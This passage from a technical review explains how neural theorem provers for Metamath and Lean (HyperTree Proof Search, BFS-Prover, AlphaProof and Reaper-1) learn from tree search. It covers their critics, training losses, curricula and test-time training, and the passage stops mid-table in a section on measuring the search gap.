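In Metamath and Equations, a minimal proof is one with the fewest steps, but in Lean the researchers minimized the total running time of the tactics. After three days of training, the model had proved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems this way, against 47.5% when they minimized depth. It also used `simp`, a slow and powerful simplifier, over a third less often, and rewriting about three times as often. Minimizing running time discourages the shift to fewer and heavier tactics that Wang and colleagues saw in Reaper-1.

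Keeping only the shortest proof may still waste information. Zombori and Indruck (2025), in *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving*, studied this with plCoP, a prover for first-order logic that uses Monte Carlo tree search and expert iteration. They ignored the visit counts and asked how a policy should learn from several proofs of one theorem. Let p_i be the probability that the policy gives to the i-th known proof. They compared several training losses, including these three:

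- The usual method treats each proof as a separate example and minimizes −Σ log p_i. This pushes the policy to make all the proofs equally likely, including the clumsy ones.
- Minimizing −log Σ p_i only requires the total probability to be high. In practice, almost all of it often ends up on the proof that was likeliest at the start.
- A newer formula, Libra-loss, raises the total while trying to preserve the ratios. If two proofs start at 20% and 1%, the first should remain about twenty times as likely as the second.

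In plCoP, the shortest proof was the best single proof to train on, but methods that balanced all the known proofs did better. The poor results for "all proofs" in Lample and colleagues' table may therefore come from giving every proof the same weight. However, plCoP chooses among a limited set of inferences, so its result may not carry over to provers that write tactics as text.

### Results of the full system

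In the main Metamath experiment, which used more hardware than the ablations, training raised pass@8 on the test theorems from 55.8% to 65.6% and pass@32 from 61.2% to 72.4%. The trained system solved more theorems with 8 searches than the original model did with 32.

Lample and colleagues also ran a control without training, as Polu and colleagues had done. Given the same number of attempts on the Metamath validation theorems, the fixed model leveled off at 66%, while the model that kept training passed 74% after seven days. Their loop runs search and training continuously rather than in separate rounds. The programs that run the searches load new weights every five minutes, and proofs enter a queue that discards the oldest examples when it is full. On Equations, progress was slower when the programs loaded new weights every hour or every six hours.

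### What the critic learns from failed branches

The policy's best training sets leave out failed branches, but the critic needs them. After each search, the program collects goals to train the critic. Solved goals get a target of 1, and invalid goals get 0. A goal that is still open but has enough visits gets the average value Q of its best tactic. In the example tree, the impossible goal n + k ≤ n would enter the critic's data with a low target, although none of its tactics would appear in the policy's data.

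To see how much the critic contributes, Lample and colleagues removed it and gave every unexplored goal the value 0.5. They also tried a "hard" critic, trained with a target of 0 for every goal the search did not solve.

| Critic | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded targets | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| Hard targets | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| None | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |

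Removing the critic lowered the score on the Metamath test theorems by 5.2 points, more than the three-point difference between minimal proofs and copied choices. On Equations, the hard critic did worse than no critic at all, because labeling every open goal unprovable is too pessimistic. Data from failed searches helps only if it separates goals that look hopeless from goals that are merely unfinished.

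The critic's benefit is hard to attribute because the critic shares weights with the policy. Training the critic on failed goals also changes the network that proposes tactics, even though its tactic examples include no failed tactics. The ablation removes the critic from both search and training, so it cannot show which of the two mattered. Critics may matter less in other kinds of prover. Zombori and Indruck cite earlier experiments with a prover similar to plCoP, in which the critic had only a minor effect.

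Newer critics estimate how much work is left. Kripner and Straka train NanoProof's critic to predict the depth of the remaining proof, while Reaper-1's critic estimates how much search remains. Like HyperTree Proof Search, both programs discard a tactic as soon as Lean rejects it, so rejected tactics leave no branch in the tree.

### BFS-Prover's filter and its use of errors

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, use best-first search with a 7-billion-parameter policy and no critic. They start with about 900,000 statements that have no proofs, and begin each round by filtering out the easy ones. To do this, they run the search with beam search, a deterministic method that returns the policy's most probable tactics, here 32 for each goal. They remove any statement this proves from the pool and exclude its proof from the training data. They then search for proofs of the remaining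 statements by sampling tactics at random, and add the proofs they find to the training data.

The filter keeps proofs with at least some steps outside the policy's usual choices, and it prevents easy problems from dominating the data. But "easy" here means easy for the policy with search. Without search, the policy might still fail on many of the discarded statements, and could have learned from their proofs. Xin and colleagues report no run without the filter, so its effect is unknown.

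Proofs grew longer over the rounds, from an average of 10.2 tactics in an early sample to 16.7 in a later one, whereas Polu and colleagues' proofs grew shorter. Xin and colleagues read the growth as a sign that the prover can find deeper proofs. But some of the growth follows from the method, because each statement leaves the pool once proved and later rounds work on the statements that remain.

Even a hard proof contains many easy steps. For BFS-Prover-V2, Xin and colleagues therefore filter individual tactics by the probability the current policy assigns them. They drop the most probable tactics because the policy has nothing to learn from them. They also drop the least probable ones, which in their case studies were often poor choices, such as a powerful tactic with many unnecessary arguments on a simple goal. The policy trains on the rest, so in each round it learns tactics to which it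 already assigned a moderate probability.

The original BFS-Prover also learns from Lean's error messages. At each goal on a finished proof, the researchers pair the tactic that the proof used, a_w, with a tactic that caused an error at the same goal, a_l. For the theorem in the example tree, a pair could consist of `induction k` and `rw h₀`, which fails because `h₀` is an inequality and `rw` needs an equation or an equivalence. They then train with direct preference optimization, which minimizes the average over all pairs of

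$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[r(s,a_w)-r(s,a_l)\big]\Big), \qquad r(s,a)=\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here s is the goal, p_θ is the policy being trained, p_ref is a fixed copy of the policy from before training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity r measures how much more or less probable a tactic has become. At the start, both values of r are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With the published setting β = 10, the loss falls to about 0.02 once the good tactic is 20% more probable than before and the bad one 20% less. After this modest change, the remaining loss does little to push the policy further.

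These pairs train the policy on only one kind of failure, tactics that Lean rejects with an error. In the example, `transitivity n` and `apply le_of_eq` both run without an error, so neither can be the losing tactic in a pair. The policy therefore learns nothing from the pairs about legal tactics that lead to a dead end.

The gain from the pairs was small. After ordinary fine-tuning, the prover solved 64.58% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 searches per problem and 70.38% with 2,048. After another round of training on the pairs, the scores were 64.98% and 70.83%. Each difference is about one problem out of 244, while repeated runs varied by three to four percentage points. The improvement appears at every search budget, which is why Xin and colleagues call it consistent, but they pooled the same runs to get the results for different budgets, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it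 would be from separate runs.

Even so, BFS-Prover scored higher than two earlier provers that used critics, InternLM2.5-StepProver (65.9%) and HunyuanProver (68.4%). The three differ in their models, data and budgets, so the comparison shows only that a prover can score well without a critic.

### Training on every legal step

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, kept legal steps from the search whether or not they belonged to a proof. They used BFS-Prover to explore an existing set of formal problems, made it try up to 32 different tactics at each goal, including ones it would rarely choose, and continued the search after it had found a proof. They then removed duplicates, steps that Lean had rejected, and examples too similar to the test problems. Adding human proofs from mathlib brought the total to about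 20 million steps. They trained a new model on these once, without expert iteration.

With one search per problem, the new model solved 59.5% of the miniF2F test problems by trying eight tactics per goal, and BFS-Prover solved 55.5% with two in the same researchers' tests. With four tactics per goal, the new model solved 56.6%, only about one point more than BFS-Prover. Because the new model searched more widely, its higher score may not contradict the result from HyperTree Proof Search. The pattern is clearer on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, where BFS-Prover solved 12.4% with two tactics per goal and the new model solved 13.0% with four and 20.8% with 32. Much of the gain may therefore come from the wider search, although a policy trained on varied tactics may also make better use of the extra width.

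Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on this data may not always prioritize finishing the proof. It has learned which steps are possible at a goal, but not which ones led to a proof. They compensate with a search program that tries many tactics per goal at first and fewer as the search goes on. This raised the miniF2F score to 60.7%.

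## AlphaProof

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's prover for Lean. Like HyperTree Proof Search, it uses a policy and a critic to guide a tree search and trains both on what the search finds, but runs this loop on a far larger scale. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced the system and reported that it solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, November 2025) gives its settings and further test results. Kripner and Straka, who modeled NanoProof on AlphaProof, describe how the search works.

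### A million translated problems

People have written too few formal problems for a loop of this size, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean, starting with about one million of them. The translator only had to supply statements, because the search looked for the proofs. In the weeks before the Olympiad, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. Hubert and colleagues tested the translator on 50 problems from the IMO and 50 from the Putnam competition.

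A translation can be wrong in a way that Lean cannot detect. Suppose the translator drops `h₀`, the assumption that n ≤ m, from the theorem n + k ≤ m + k. The resulting statement is valid Lean but false, for example when n = 1 and m = k = 0. A prover that could only look for proofs would waste every attempt on it. Hubert and colleagues set a "disprove rate" of 50%, so AlphaProof tries to prove the negation in half of its attempts. Once it succeeds, it stops attempting the statement. The disproof is a proof that Lean has checked, so the network can train on it too. However, half of the attempts on every true statement also go to its negation, and these cannot succeed.

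Some mistranslations are still provable, and these do little harm in training because the proof is valid Lean whether or not the statement matches the original problem. In a competition the statement has to match, and people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

### The network and its training data

The policy and the critic share one network of 3 billion parameters. An 18-layer encoder processes the goal, and a 24-layer decoder generates tactics. The critic spreads its estimate over 64 bins, compared with the eleven letters that Polu and colleagues used. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the size as 30 billion parameters, but this seems to be a slip, because a network with the layer count and width that Hubert and colleagues list would have roughly 3 billion.

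AlphaProof's network first trained on a dataset of 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. It then trained briefly on human proofs, with 500 updates on 300,000 pairs of a proof state and a tactic from mathlib. Finally, it went through a loop of search and training, with a million updates of 4,096 examples each. One-tenth of these examples came from mathlib, and the rest came from a buffer of up to 60 million pairs that AlphaProof had found itself.

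AlphaZero, the game-playing program on which Google DeepMind based AlphaProof, trains its network to match the search's visit counts. Lample and colleagues got poor results with this method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* explains that the visit counts at the root of AlphaProof's tree can also yield an improved policy. According to Google DeepMind, however, AlphaProof's training loop reinforces the language model with each proof it finds and verifies. NanoProof does the same. By these accounts, AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's search but not its training target, and the policy gets no examples from branches the search abandoned.

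### One search

AlphaProof uses Monte Carlo tree search and samples six tactics from the policy whenever it expands a goal. Its search tree has two kinds of node. An OR node is a goal, and one successful tactic is enough to prove it. An AND node appears when a tactic leaves several goals, all of which need proofs.

The critic estimates how long the remaining proof will be. Kripner and Straka give the reward for a finished proof as −d, where d is the number of tactics on the longest branch of the proof tree (its depth). The proof of n + k ≤ m + k by induction has four tactics, but its longest branch has three (`induction k`, `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` and `exact k_ih`), so the reward is −3. This reward favors proofs that split a problem into separate parts over proofs that form one long chain.

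Under such a reward, the value of an AND node with subgoals g₁, …, g_m is the value of its hardest subgoal:

$$V = \min_{i} V(g_i)$$

*AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's developers, describes the same rule. HyperTree Proof Search instead multiplies the subgoals' estimated chances of being proved, so every goal a tactic leaves lowers the tactic's value. Ten subgoals with a chance of 0.9 each would give it a value of only 0.35. In AlphaProof, nine easy subgoals beside a hard one do not lower the estimate. The rule is also a reason to start with the hardest subgoal, because proofs of the others are useless if that one fails.

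Six tactics is a small sample. If the policy gives the right tactic a probability of 5%, six independent samples will include it with probability 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A Go program searches again after each move, but AlphaProof makes only one search per attempt, so an unlucky sample at the theorem itself would restrict the rest of the search. AlphaProof therefore uses progressive sampling, which adds new tactics at goals that the search has already expanded.

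Hubert and colleagues list two constants for deciding when to sample more tactics, C = 0.01 and α = 0.6. Under the usual rule of this form, a goal with N visits gets another round of samples once C·N^α exceeds the number of rounds so far. If AlphaProof uses the constants this way, a goal gets its second round after about 2,150 visits, so a short search can try only the first six tactics at each goal.

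Another setting suggests that the policy's ranking of those six has little effect on the search. When the program chooses a branch, it flattens the policy's probabilities with a temperature of 200. By the usual definition, this raises each probability to the power 1/200, so a tactic with a probability of 90% gets only about 3.5% more weight than one with a probability of 0.1%. The policy would matter mainly for which tactics enter the tree, while the choice among them would depend on the critic's estimates and the visit counts. A policy used without search depends entirely on the probabilities that the search flattens.

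### Choosing statements and budgets

AlphaProof's scheduler, which Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker, selects which statement to attempt next and how many simulations to run on it.

AlphaProof's rule for choosing statements, which NanoProof adopted, favors those at the edge of the prover's ability. The rule takes effect after eight attempts at a statement, and a statement counts as fully proved after twelve successes in a row. Statements that the prover solves some of the time are called "interesting" and have the most weight. An undecided statement, which the prover has never solved, has a tenth of that weight, a fully proved one has a thousandth, and a disproved one has none.

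The budget starts at 250 simulations, grows by a factor of 1.17 after each failure and stops growing at 16,000. After n failures it is

$$b_n = \min(16{,}000,\; 250 \times 1.17^{\,n})$$

which is about 1,200 simulations after ten failures and 5,800 after twenty. It reaches the cap after 27, and by then the failed attempts add up to about 100,000 simulations. Easy statements stay cheap, while a stubborn one eventually gets a search 64 times as large as the first.

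In expert iteration terms, the expert becomes stronger on exactly the problems that the current policy cannot solve with a short search. Wang and colleagues also raised the search limit for Reaper-1, but in stages and for all problems together. In AlphaProof, proofs that took 250 simulations and proofs that took 16,000 can enter the same buffer, and the policy trains on their tactics in the same way. The policy probably learns more from a proof found by a long search, because that proof is more likely to contain a tactic that the policy rarely generates.

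### Test-time reinforcement learning

When ordinary search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can continue training on that problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* defines this method, test-time reinforcement learning, as adapting the model to a specific problem at inference, when a model's weights are normally fixed.

When AlphaProof has not found a proof of the target problem, it generates variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and related lemmas. For the theorem that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k, the variants could include the special case k = 1, the strict version with < in place of ≤, and a version with products in place of sums. AlphaProof searches for proofs of the variants, trains on those it finds and tries again with the improved network. Google DeepMind ran this loop during the 2024 contest until AlphaProof found a full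 solution.

This is expert iteration with a curriculum built around one target problem. A variant is useful if the current prover can solve it and the solution contains a step that the target also needs. The method can fail when all the variants the prover can solve are too easy to help with the target, or when the target depends on an idea that none of its variants require.

Hubert and colleagues changed several settings for this kind of training:

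| Setting | Main training | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in the first search | 250 | 125 |
| Growth after each failure | × 1.17 | × 2 |
| Largest search | 16,000 | No cap listed |
| Size of the buffer | 60 million pairs | 20 million pairs |
| Share of examples from outside the buffer | 10% | 25% |

The budget for a variant starts lower but grows much faster, reaching 16,000 simulations after seven failures. The examples from outside the buffer include mathlib pairs and, in test-time training, samples from the main model. These examples presumably keep the network from losing its general skills while it trains on a narrow set of statements.

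Running more tree search doesn't change the network's weights, so the results remain only in the search tree. Test-time training stores some of those results in the weights, where they can help the network prove the next variant and eventually the target problem. What the policy learns from search this way may help only with problems close to the target.

### Solve rates from two minutes to 500 days

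Hubert and colleagues report how solve rates on formal-IMO, a collection of Olympiad problems in Lean, rise with computation. They measure computation in time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. 500 TPU-days is one chip running for 500 days, or 500 chips running for one day if the work divides evenly.

| Method | Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
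| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The two search rows use the same method with different compute budgets. Giving the search 360 times as much computation raised the score by 22.7 points in number theory, 8.3 in algebra and 2.3 in combinatorics. Number theory started below algebra and ended above it, so the policy seems able to solve many number theory problems, but only with a long search.

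The second and third rows differ in both the method and the amount of computation. Test-time training at 50 TPU-days scored 14.8 points higher in algebra than tree search at 12 TPU-hours, but it also used 100 times as much computation. A fair comparison needs a tree search at 50 TPU-days, which the table lacks. As a rough estimate, if search kept gaining the same number of points for every tenfold increase in computation, it would reach about 60% in algebra and 15% in combinatorics, less than test-time training achieved. It would reach 79% in number theory, more than test-time training achieved, although such a steep rise would probably have slowed.

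The results on Putnam problems also hint that test-time training adds something that search does not. In linear algebra, more search raised the score only from 16.5% to 16.7%, while test-time training reached 27.8% and then 38.9%. But the last three percentages fit a set of only 18 problems, of which the system would have solved three, five and seven. In analysis, more search raised the score from 40.1% to 43.0%, while test-time training reached 51.8% and then 64.3%.

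The table lacks a more basic row needed to measure how much search the policy has absorbed, one for the same network with search switched off. Even the smallest budget, two TPU-minutes, includes a tree search. The table therefore cannot show the search gap, which is the difference between a policy's solve rates with and without search. It also has no row for the network before the main training, so it cannot show how much search that training replaced.

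### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem at the 2024 Olympiad. *alphaproof notes*, a summary of a lecture by Thomas Hubert, identifies them as Problems 1, 2 and 6. One of the three was the hardest problem in the contest, and only five human contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system from Google DeepMind, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which fits the low combinatorics scores in the table.

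The four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, at the top of the silver-medal range and one point below gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions by the contest's rules. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others.

### From prover to tool

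According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), issued when the details of AlphaProof appeared in *Nature*, the researchers saw limitations on other forms of difficult problems. In the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Wieser (2025) explained that he and his co-authors had deliberately released their Putnam proofs only as a PDF because of concerns about leakage. Another participant pointed out that Google DeepMind had used Gemini without Lean at the 2025 Olympiad and asked whether it had also tried AlphaProof there, but nobody in the thread answered.

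AlphaProof Nexus, a later system described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), uses AlphaProof as one component. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Lean proof with gaps and revises it using Lean's error messages. It can send the gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it reveals a false step in the language model's plan.

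In one example, the system worked on one of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The language model planned the proof, and AlphaProof proved three of the four goals on the first call. The language model judged the fourth to be too large a step and broke it into smaller lemmas. AlphaProof proved everything that remained on the next call.

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, which also maintains a shared, ranked pool of partial proofs, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler versions on those nine:

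- A basic loop of Gemini and Lean, without AlphaProof or the shared pool, solved all nine, but it cost more on the hardest ones.
- Adding AlphaProof to the basic loop made it more efficient on two of the six problems that the main comparison covers. On the other four, the difference was within the margin of error.
- AlphaProof alone, in tree-search mode, solved none.

The test favored AlphaProof in one respect, because a system with access to it had already solved the nine problems. That makes the basic loop's success more striking. But the researchers ran the loop 100 times on each problem, and they tested AlphaProof alone without the test-time training that had produced its best scores on Olympiad problems. Its failure therefore shows the limits of its tree search at this level, but leaves open what the full method could do.

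AlphaProof added about 27.5 TPU-hours, or $60, to the cost of each problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a broader shift from specialized trained systems toward simple loops around general language models. The full version still does better on the hardest problems, but they expect its advantage may shrink as language models improve.

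## What it could mean for a policy to absorb search

Suppose a prover at first needs a long tree search to prove n + k ≤ m + k, and after several rounds of expert iteration its raw policy can prove the theorem alone. The policy has taken over some of the work of the search, but it could have done so in three different ways:

- It may propose better tactics. Before training, the policy gave `induction k` a low probability, and now it gives it a high one. It doesn't compare any alternatives.
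- It may search in the text that it generates. For example, the model writes that transitivity through n would leave the goal n + k ≤ n, notices that this is false for k = 1, drops the idea and turns to induction. This is written search.
- It may search inside its layers. The network compares several tactics before it produces the first token, and only the winner appears in the output. This is hidden search.

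The ways a policy can absorb search differ in how much computation they need when the policy runs. Better proposals need no extra computation. Written search uses extra tokens, sometimes a great many. Hidden search uses no extra tokens, but the network's fixed number of layers limits how much comparing it can do before producing each token. Written search is also easier for researchers to detect because it leaves a readable record, while hidden search shows only in the network's internal activations.

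### The search gap and the exchange rate

Two measures describe how much better a policy's proposals have become. Let R(π) be the share of statements that the raw policy π proves in one attempt, and S(π, b) the share that it proves with a search budget of b. The search gap is the difference S(π, b) − R(π). If π₀ is the policy before training and π₁ the policy after it, the share of the original gap that training has closed is

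$$\frac{R(\pi_1)-R(\pi_0)}{S(\pi_0,b)-R(\pi_0)}$$

The exchange rate is the amount of search the old policy needs to match the new one, here the budget b* for which S(π₀, b*) = R(π₁). It also applies when both policies search. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Reaper-1 proved 152 of the 244 miniF2F test problems with 32 searches per problem before reinforcement learning, and 191 with only 8 searches after it. The old policy would therefore need more than four times as much search to match the new one.

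Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured a similar rate for Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, varying their size and the length of training, and tested snapshots with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. On a 9 × 9 board, a tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in computation during play, down to a tree with a single node. Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than in training, and suggests that the two trade so evenly because a search has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it in all positions. Some of the extra training computation went into larger networks, so the rate does not isolate what a network of fixed size learns from search.

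### A ten-step proof

Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and at each step a tactic sampled from the policy is right with probability 0.5. The raw policy gets one try per step and fails if any tactic is wrong, so it succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Now add a search program that samples eight tactics at each step, as Polu and colleagues did, and assume that it always recognizes a right one. A step then fails only if all eight tactics are wrong. The chance of a complete proof is

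$$(1-0.5^8)^{10} \approx 96\%$$

and the search gap is 96 percentage points.

Suppose training raises the probability at each step from 0.5 to 0.8. The raw policy now succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, which closes about 11% of the original gap. To do as well, the old policy would need m tries per step, where 1 − 0.5^m = 0.8, so m = log₂ 5, or about 2.3. The trained policy has absorbed that much search, even though it makes only one try per step and has no inner search.

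The share of the gap that training closes depends heavily on the length of the proof. For a one-step proof, the same training would close 60% of the gap instead of 11%, because errors would not accumulate. In both cases, the old policy needs 2.3 tries per step to match the trained one, provided each step can be checked separately. If only finished proofs could be checked, the old policy would need about 116 attempts at the longer proof for a 10.7% chance of success.

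### Errors and dead ends

Most of the search's advantage in this example comes from recognizing the right tactic immediately. Without that ability, the old policy would have to try about 3,300 complete proofs to reach 96%, while the search has to try at most 80 tactics.

No real search program always recognizes the right tactics, because Lean reports errors but not dead ends, such as the impossible goal that `transitivity n` leaves in the earlier example. In tests of Reaper-1 by Wang and colleagues, Lean accepted 58% of the model's tactics before reinforcement learning, 61% after the fourth stage and 35% after the fifth. Many of the accepted tactics can't have brought a proof any closer. Kripner and Straka found that 18% of NanoProof's otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path from the theorem. Such loops are the easiest dead ends to catch because a program can compare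 the goals, whereas an impossible goal may look like a provable one.

Suppose that half of the wrong tactics in the toy case cause an error and the other half run but lead to a dead end. The program samples eight tactics, discards those that cause errors and continues with one of the rest at random. Under the old policy, a tactic that runs without error is right with probability 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, so the proof succeeds with probability (2/3)¹⁰.

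| Tries at each step | Old policy (0.5 per step) | Trained policy (0.8 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 10.7% |
| Eight, discarding errors only | 1.7% | 30.8% |
| Eight, with perfect recognition | 96.2% | Over 99.9% |

When the program can detect only errors, the old policy with search does much worse than the trained policy without search. More tries per step would not help, because the program still could not identify the right tactic among those that raise no error. The old policy would have to repeat the whole search six or seven times to match the trained policy.

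Real search programs perform between the last two rows. They keep several branches open and use a critic to rank them, but they cannot follow every branch. In this example, six of the old policy's eight tactics survive on average, so following all of them for ten steps would create about 60 million branches. Assuming perfect recognition therefore overstates how well search performs, and the figures of 11% and 2.3 tries understate what the training achieved.

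The table also shows that a wide gap after training doesn't mean the policy has learned little. When the program detects only errors, training widens the gap from 1.6 points to 20, even though the raw policy becomes over a hundred times as successful. The gap widens because better proposals also help the search.

### A memorized proof

A policy that has memorized a proof can write it out without search. Its search gap on that theorem is zero, and the old policy might need a very large search to match it. By both measures the policy has absorbed the search completely, but it has stored only one result, which may be useless for the next theorem.

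The measures are therefore informative only for statements whose proofs the policy has not seen, which is hard to guarantee. Polu and colleagues include the theorem's name in the prompt as a hint about its place in mathlib, and they acknowledge that the model could in principle memorize information about the library and retrieve it by name. Wang and colleagues filter out training data that shares any run of ten tokens with a benchmark, which removes copies but can miss reworded versions of the same problem.

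Changing the definitions would be a harder test, because a policy that has memorized the usual proof could no longer copy it word for word. *TaoBench* (2026) points out that current training pipelines rely largely on mathlib's formalizations, so it is unclear how well provers perform when the definitions change.

### A perfect first step

In the toy case, a policy that always picked the right first tactic but was otherwise unchanged would only double its chance of a complete proof, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the exchange rate would be 1.1 tries per step.

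But the steps of a real proof are not equally hard. Polu and colleagues thought their models' main limitation was that they could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, even with search. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of getting the first step of a ten-step proof right, and a 90% chance for each of the other nine. Without search, it proves the theorem 0.4% of the time. A search that makes eight tries per step and always recognizes a correct step raises this to 7.7%. If the policy instead learns to get the first step right every time, it succeeds 39% of the time without any search. Learning one kind of step can therefore help more than search does, provided it is a kind that search rarely finds.

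Choosing the right first step can also save work without raising the solve rate. In the earlier search tree for n + k ≤ m + k, half of the ten visits went to tactics that did not lead to a proof. A policy that always chose `induction k` would have avoided those visits, but the search would have found the proof either way. Solve rates don't measure this saving, so it is useful to also report how many goals the search expanded.

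### Tactics that do their own searching

Some Lean tactics are search programs themselves, so a policy can hand part of the work to them. A proof that AlphaProof found for Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad is an example. The problem gives real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 with a + b + c + d = 1 and asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

The proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in full, has only two top-level tactics. One introduces the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. With a, b, c and d as both the weights and the values, this inequality gives

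$$a^a b^b c^c d^d \le a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$$

and so removes the awkward exponents. The other tactic is `nlinarith`, which completes the proof. The policy passes it the inequality and four hints, the formulas for the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

Mathlib's documentation explains what `nlinarith` does with such facts. It assumes that the goal is false and tries to derive a contradiction. To the facts it already has, it adds that squares are never negative, as well as the products of all pairs of hypotheses. It then passes everything to `linarith`, which writes each fact in the form tᵢ < 0, tᵢ ≤ 0 or tᵢ = 0 and searches for whole numbers kᵢ ≥ 0 such that

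$$\sum_i k_i t_i = 0$$

with kᵢ > 0 for at least one of the strict inequalities. By the hypotheses this sum would have to be negative, so its being zero is a contradiction. By default, `linarith` finds the numbers with the simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear programming.

What this search finds can surprise even the person who called it. Dvořák (2023), in *Why does nlinarith succeed?*, asked on a Lean forum why the tactic could prove 2x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0 but not x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0. Another participant, Mario Carneiro, looked up the contradiction that the tactic had found in the successful case. With y for 2x² − 6x + 9, it is the identity

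$$-81 + 18y - 4x^4 + 4x^2y - y^2 = 0$$

If y were negative, no term on the left could be positive, and −81 is negative, so the sum could not be zero. Carneiro added that `nlinarith` cannot prove every true inequality of this kind, and Dvořák had been unable to predict when it would succeed.

In the Olympiad proof, the policy had to find the right inequality, the weights and the hints, and `nlinarith` searched for the combination that completes the argument. A policy that learns when `nlinarith` will succeed, and which hints it needs, has learned something valuable about that search, but `nlinarith` still carries it out. In the usual comparison, the same two lines written without a tree search would count as a success for the raw policy, even though `nlinarith` would still be searching. Another of AlphaProof's published proofs, for a Putnam problem about infinite sums, calls `aesop` as its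 second tactic, and `aesop` runs its own best-first tree search.

Automation can raise a solve rate even when the policy has learned nothing new. *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun et al., 2025) uses the structure of a model's draft proof to apply automation to larger or smaller parts of it. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover proved 50.4% of the miniF2F test problems in one attempt, up from 44.3% without it.

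Reaper-1's training moved some of the work from the search into the tactics, so how much search it replaced depends heavily on what one counts. On the 151 problems that three successive versions all solved, the average tree for a successful search shrank by 95%, from 2,368 nodes before reinforcement learning to 119 after it. Over all 244 test problems, Lean ran 76% fewer tactics, down from 24.6 million to 6.0 million, but its total running time rose from 699 hours to 805.

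Wang and colleagues call this "search-interaction compression." It accounts for only part of the improvement. By the fourth of five training stages, the average tree had already shrunk to 162 nodes, while the median tactic had grown only from 19 characters to 23. The policy had evidently become better at choosing tactics, although it also called automation directly in 33% of its steps, up from 26%. If the exchange rate counted only nodes or tactics, work that Lean now does would be attributed to the policy, so the budget should include Lean's running time. Repeating the test with the searching tactics disabled would show how much the policy depends on them.

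### Equal scores from different algorithms

Even with automation disabled, a solve rate would not show how the policy arrives at its tactics. In the toy case, the trained policy picks the right tactic with probability 0.8. It may have learned better habits, but a network with the old habits could do equally well by considering two or three candidates internally and recognizing the right one, since two tries would succeed 75% of the time and three 87.5%. The exchange rate of 2.3 tries means only that training has the same effect as that much search, not that the network performs it.

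Experiments with much simpler networks show that this is a practical problem. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Earlier work had found networks that represent each number as an angle and add the angles. Networks with a similar structure tended to use a different kind of method, and some ran several imperfect copies of it in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could change which method it used. Correct answers alone would not show which method a network used.

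A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that both methods carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, though they differ in detail. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how abstractly one describes them. Researchers who examine a prover's layers would likewise first have to decide what counts as search. They might, for example, require that the network represent several candidate tactics, predict the goals each would leave, and use those predictions to choose among them.

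## The policy alone against the policy with search

None of the prover papers in this section measured the search gap directly, which would require running one trained policy with and without its search program, with the same amount of compute. Some gave the same policy a larger or smaller search, some changed how the search chooses branches, and one replaced the search tree with independent samples.

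### Reaper-1 with a smaller search

Reaper-1, the 1.7-billion-parameter prover that Wang and colleagues trained, solves 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (79.9%) with 32 searches per problem and up to 8,192 simulations in each. They lowered the limit on simulations and kept everything else the same:

| Simulations allowed per search | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
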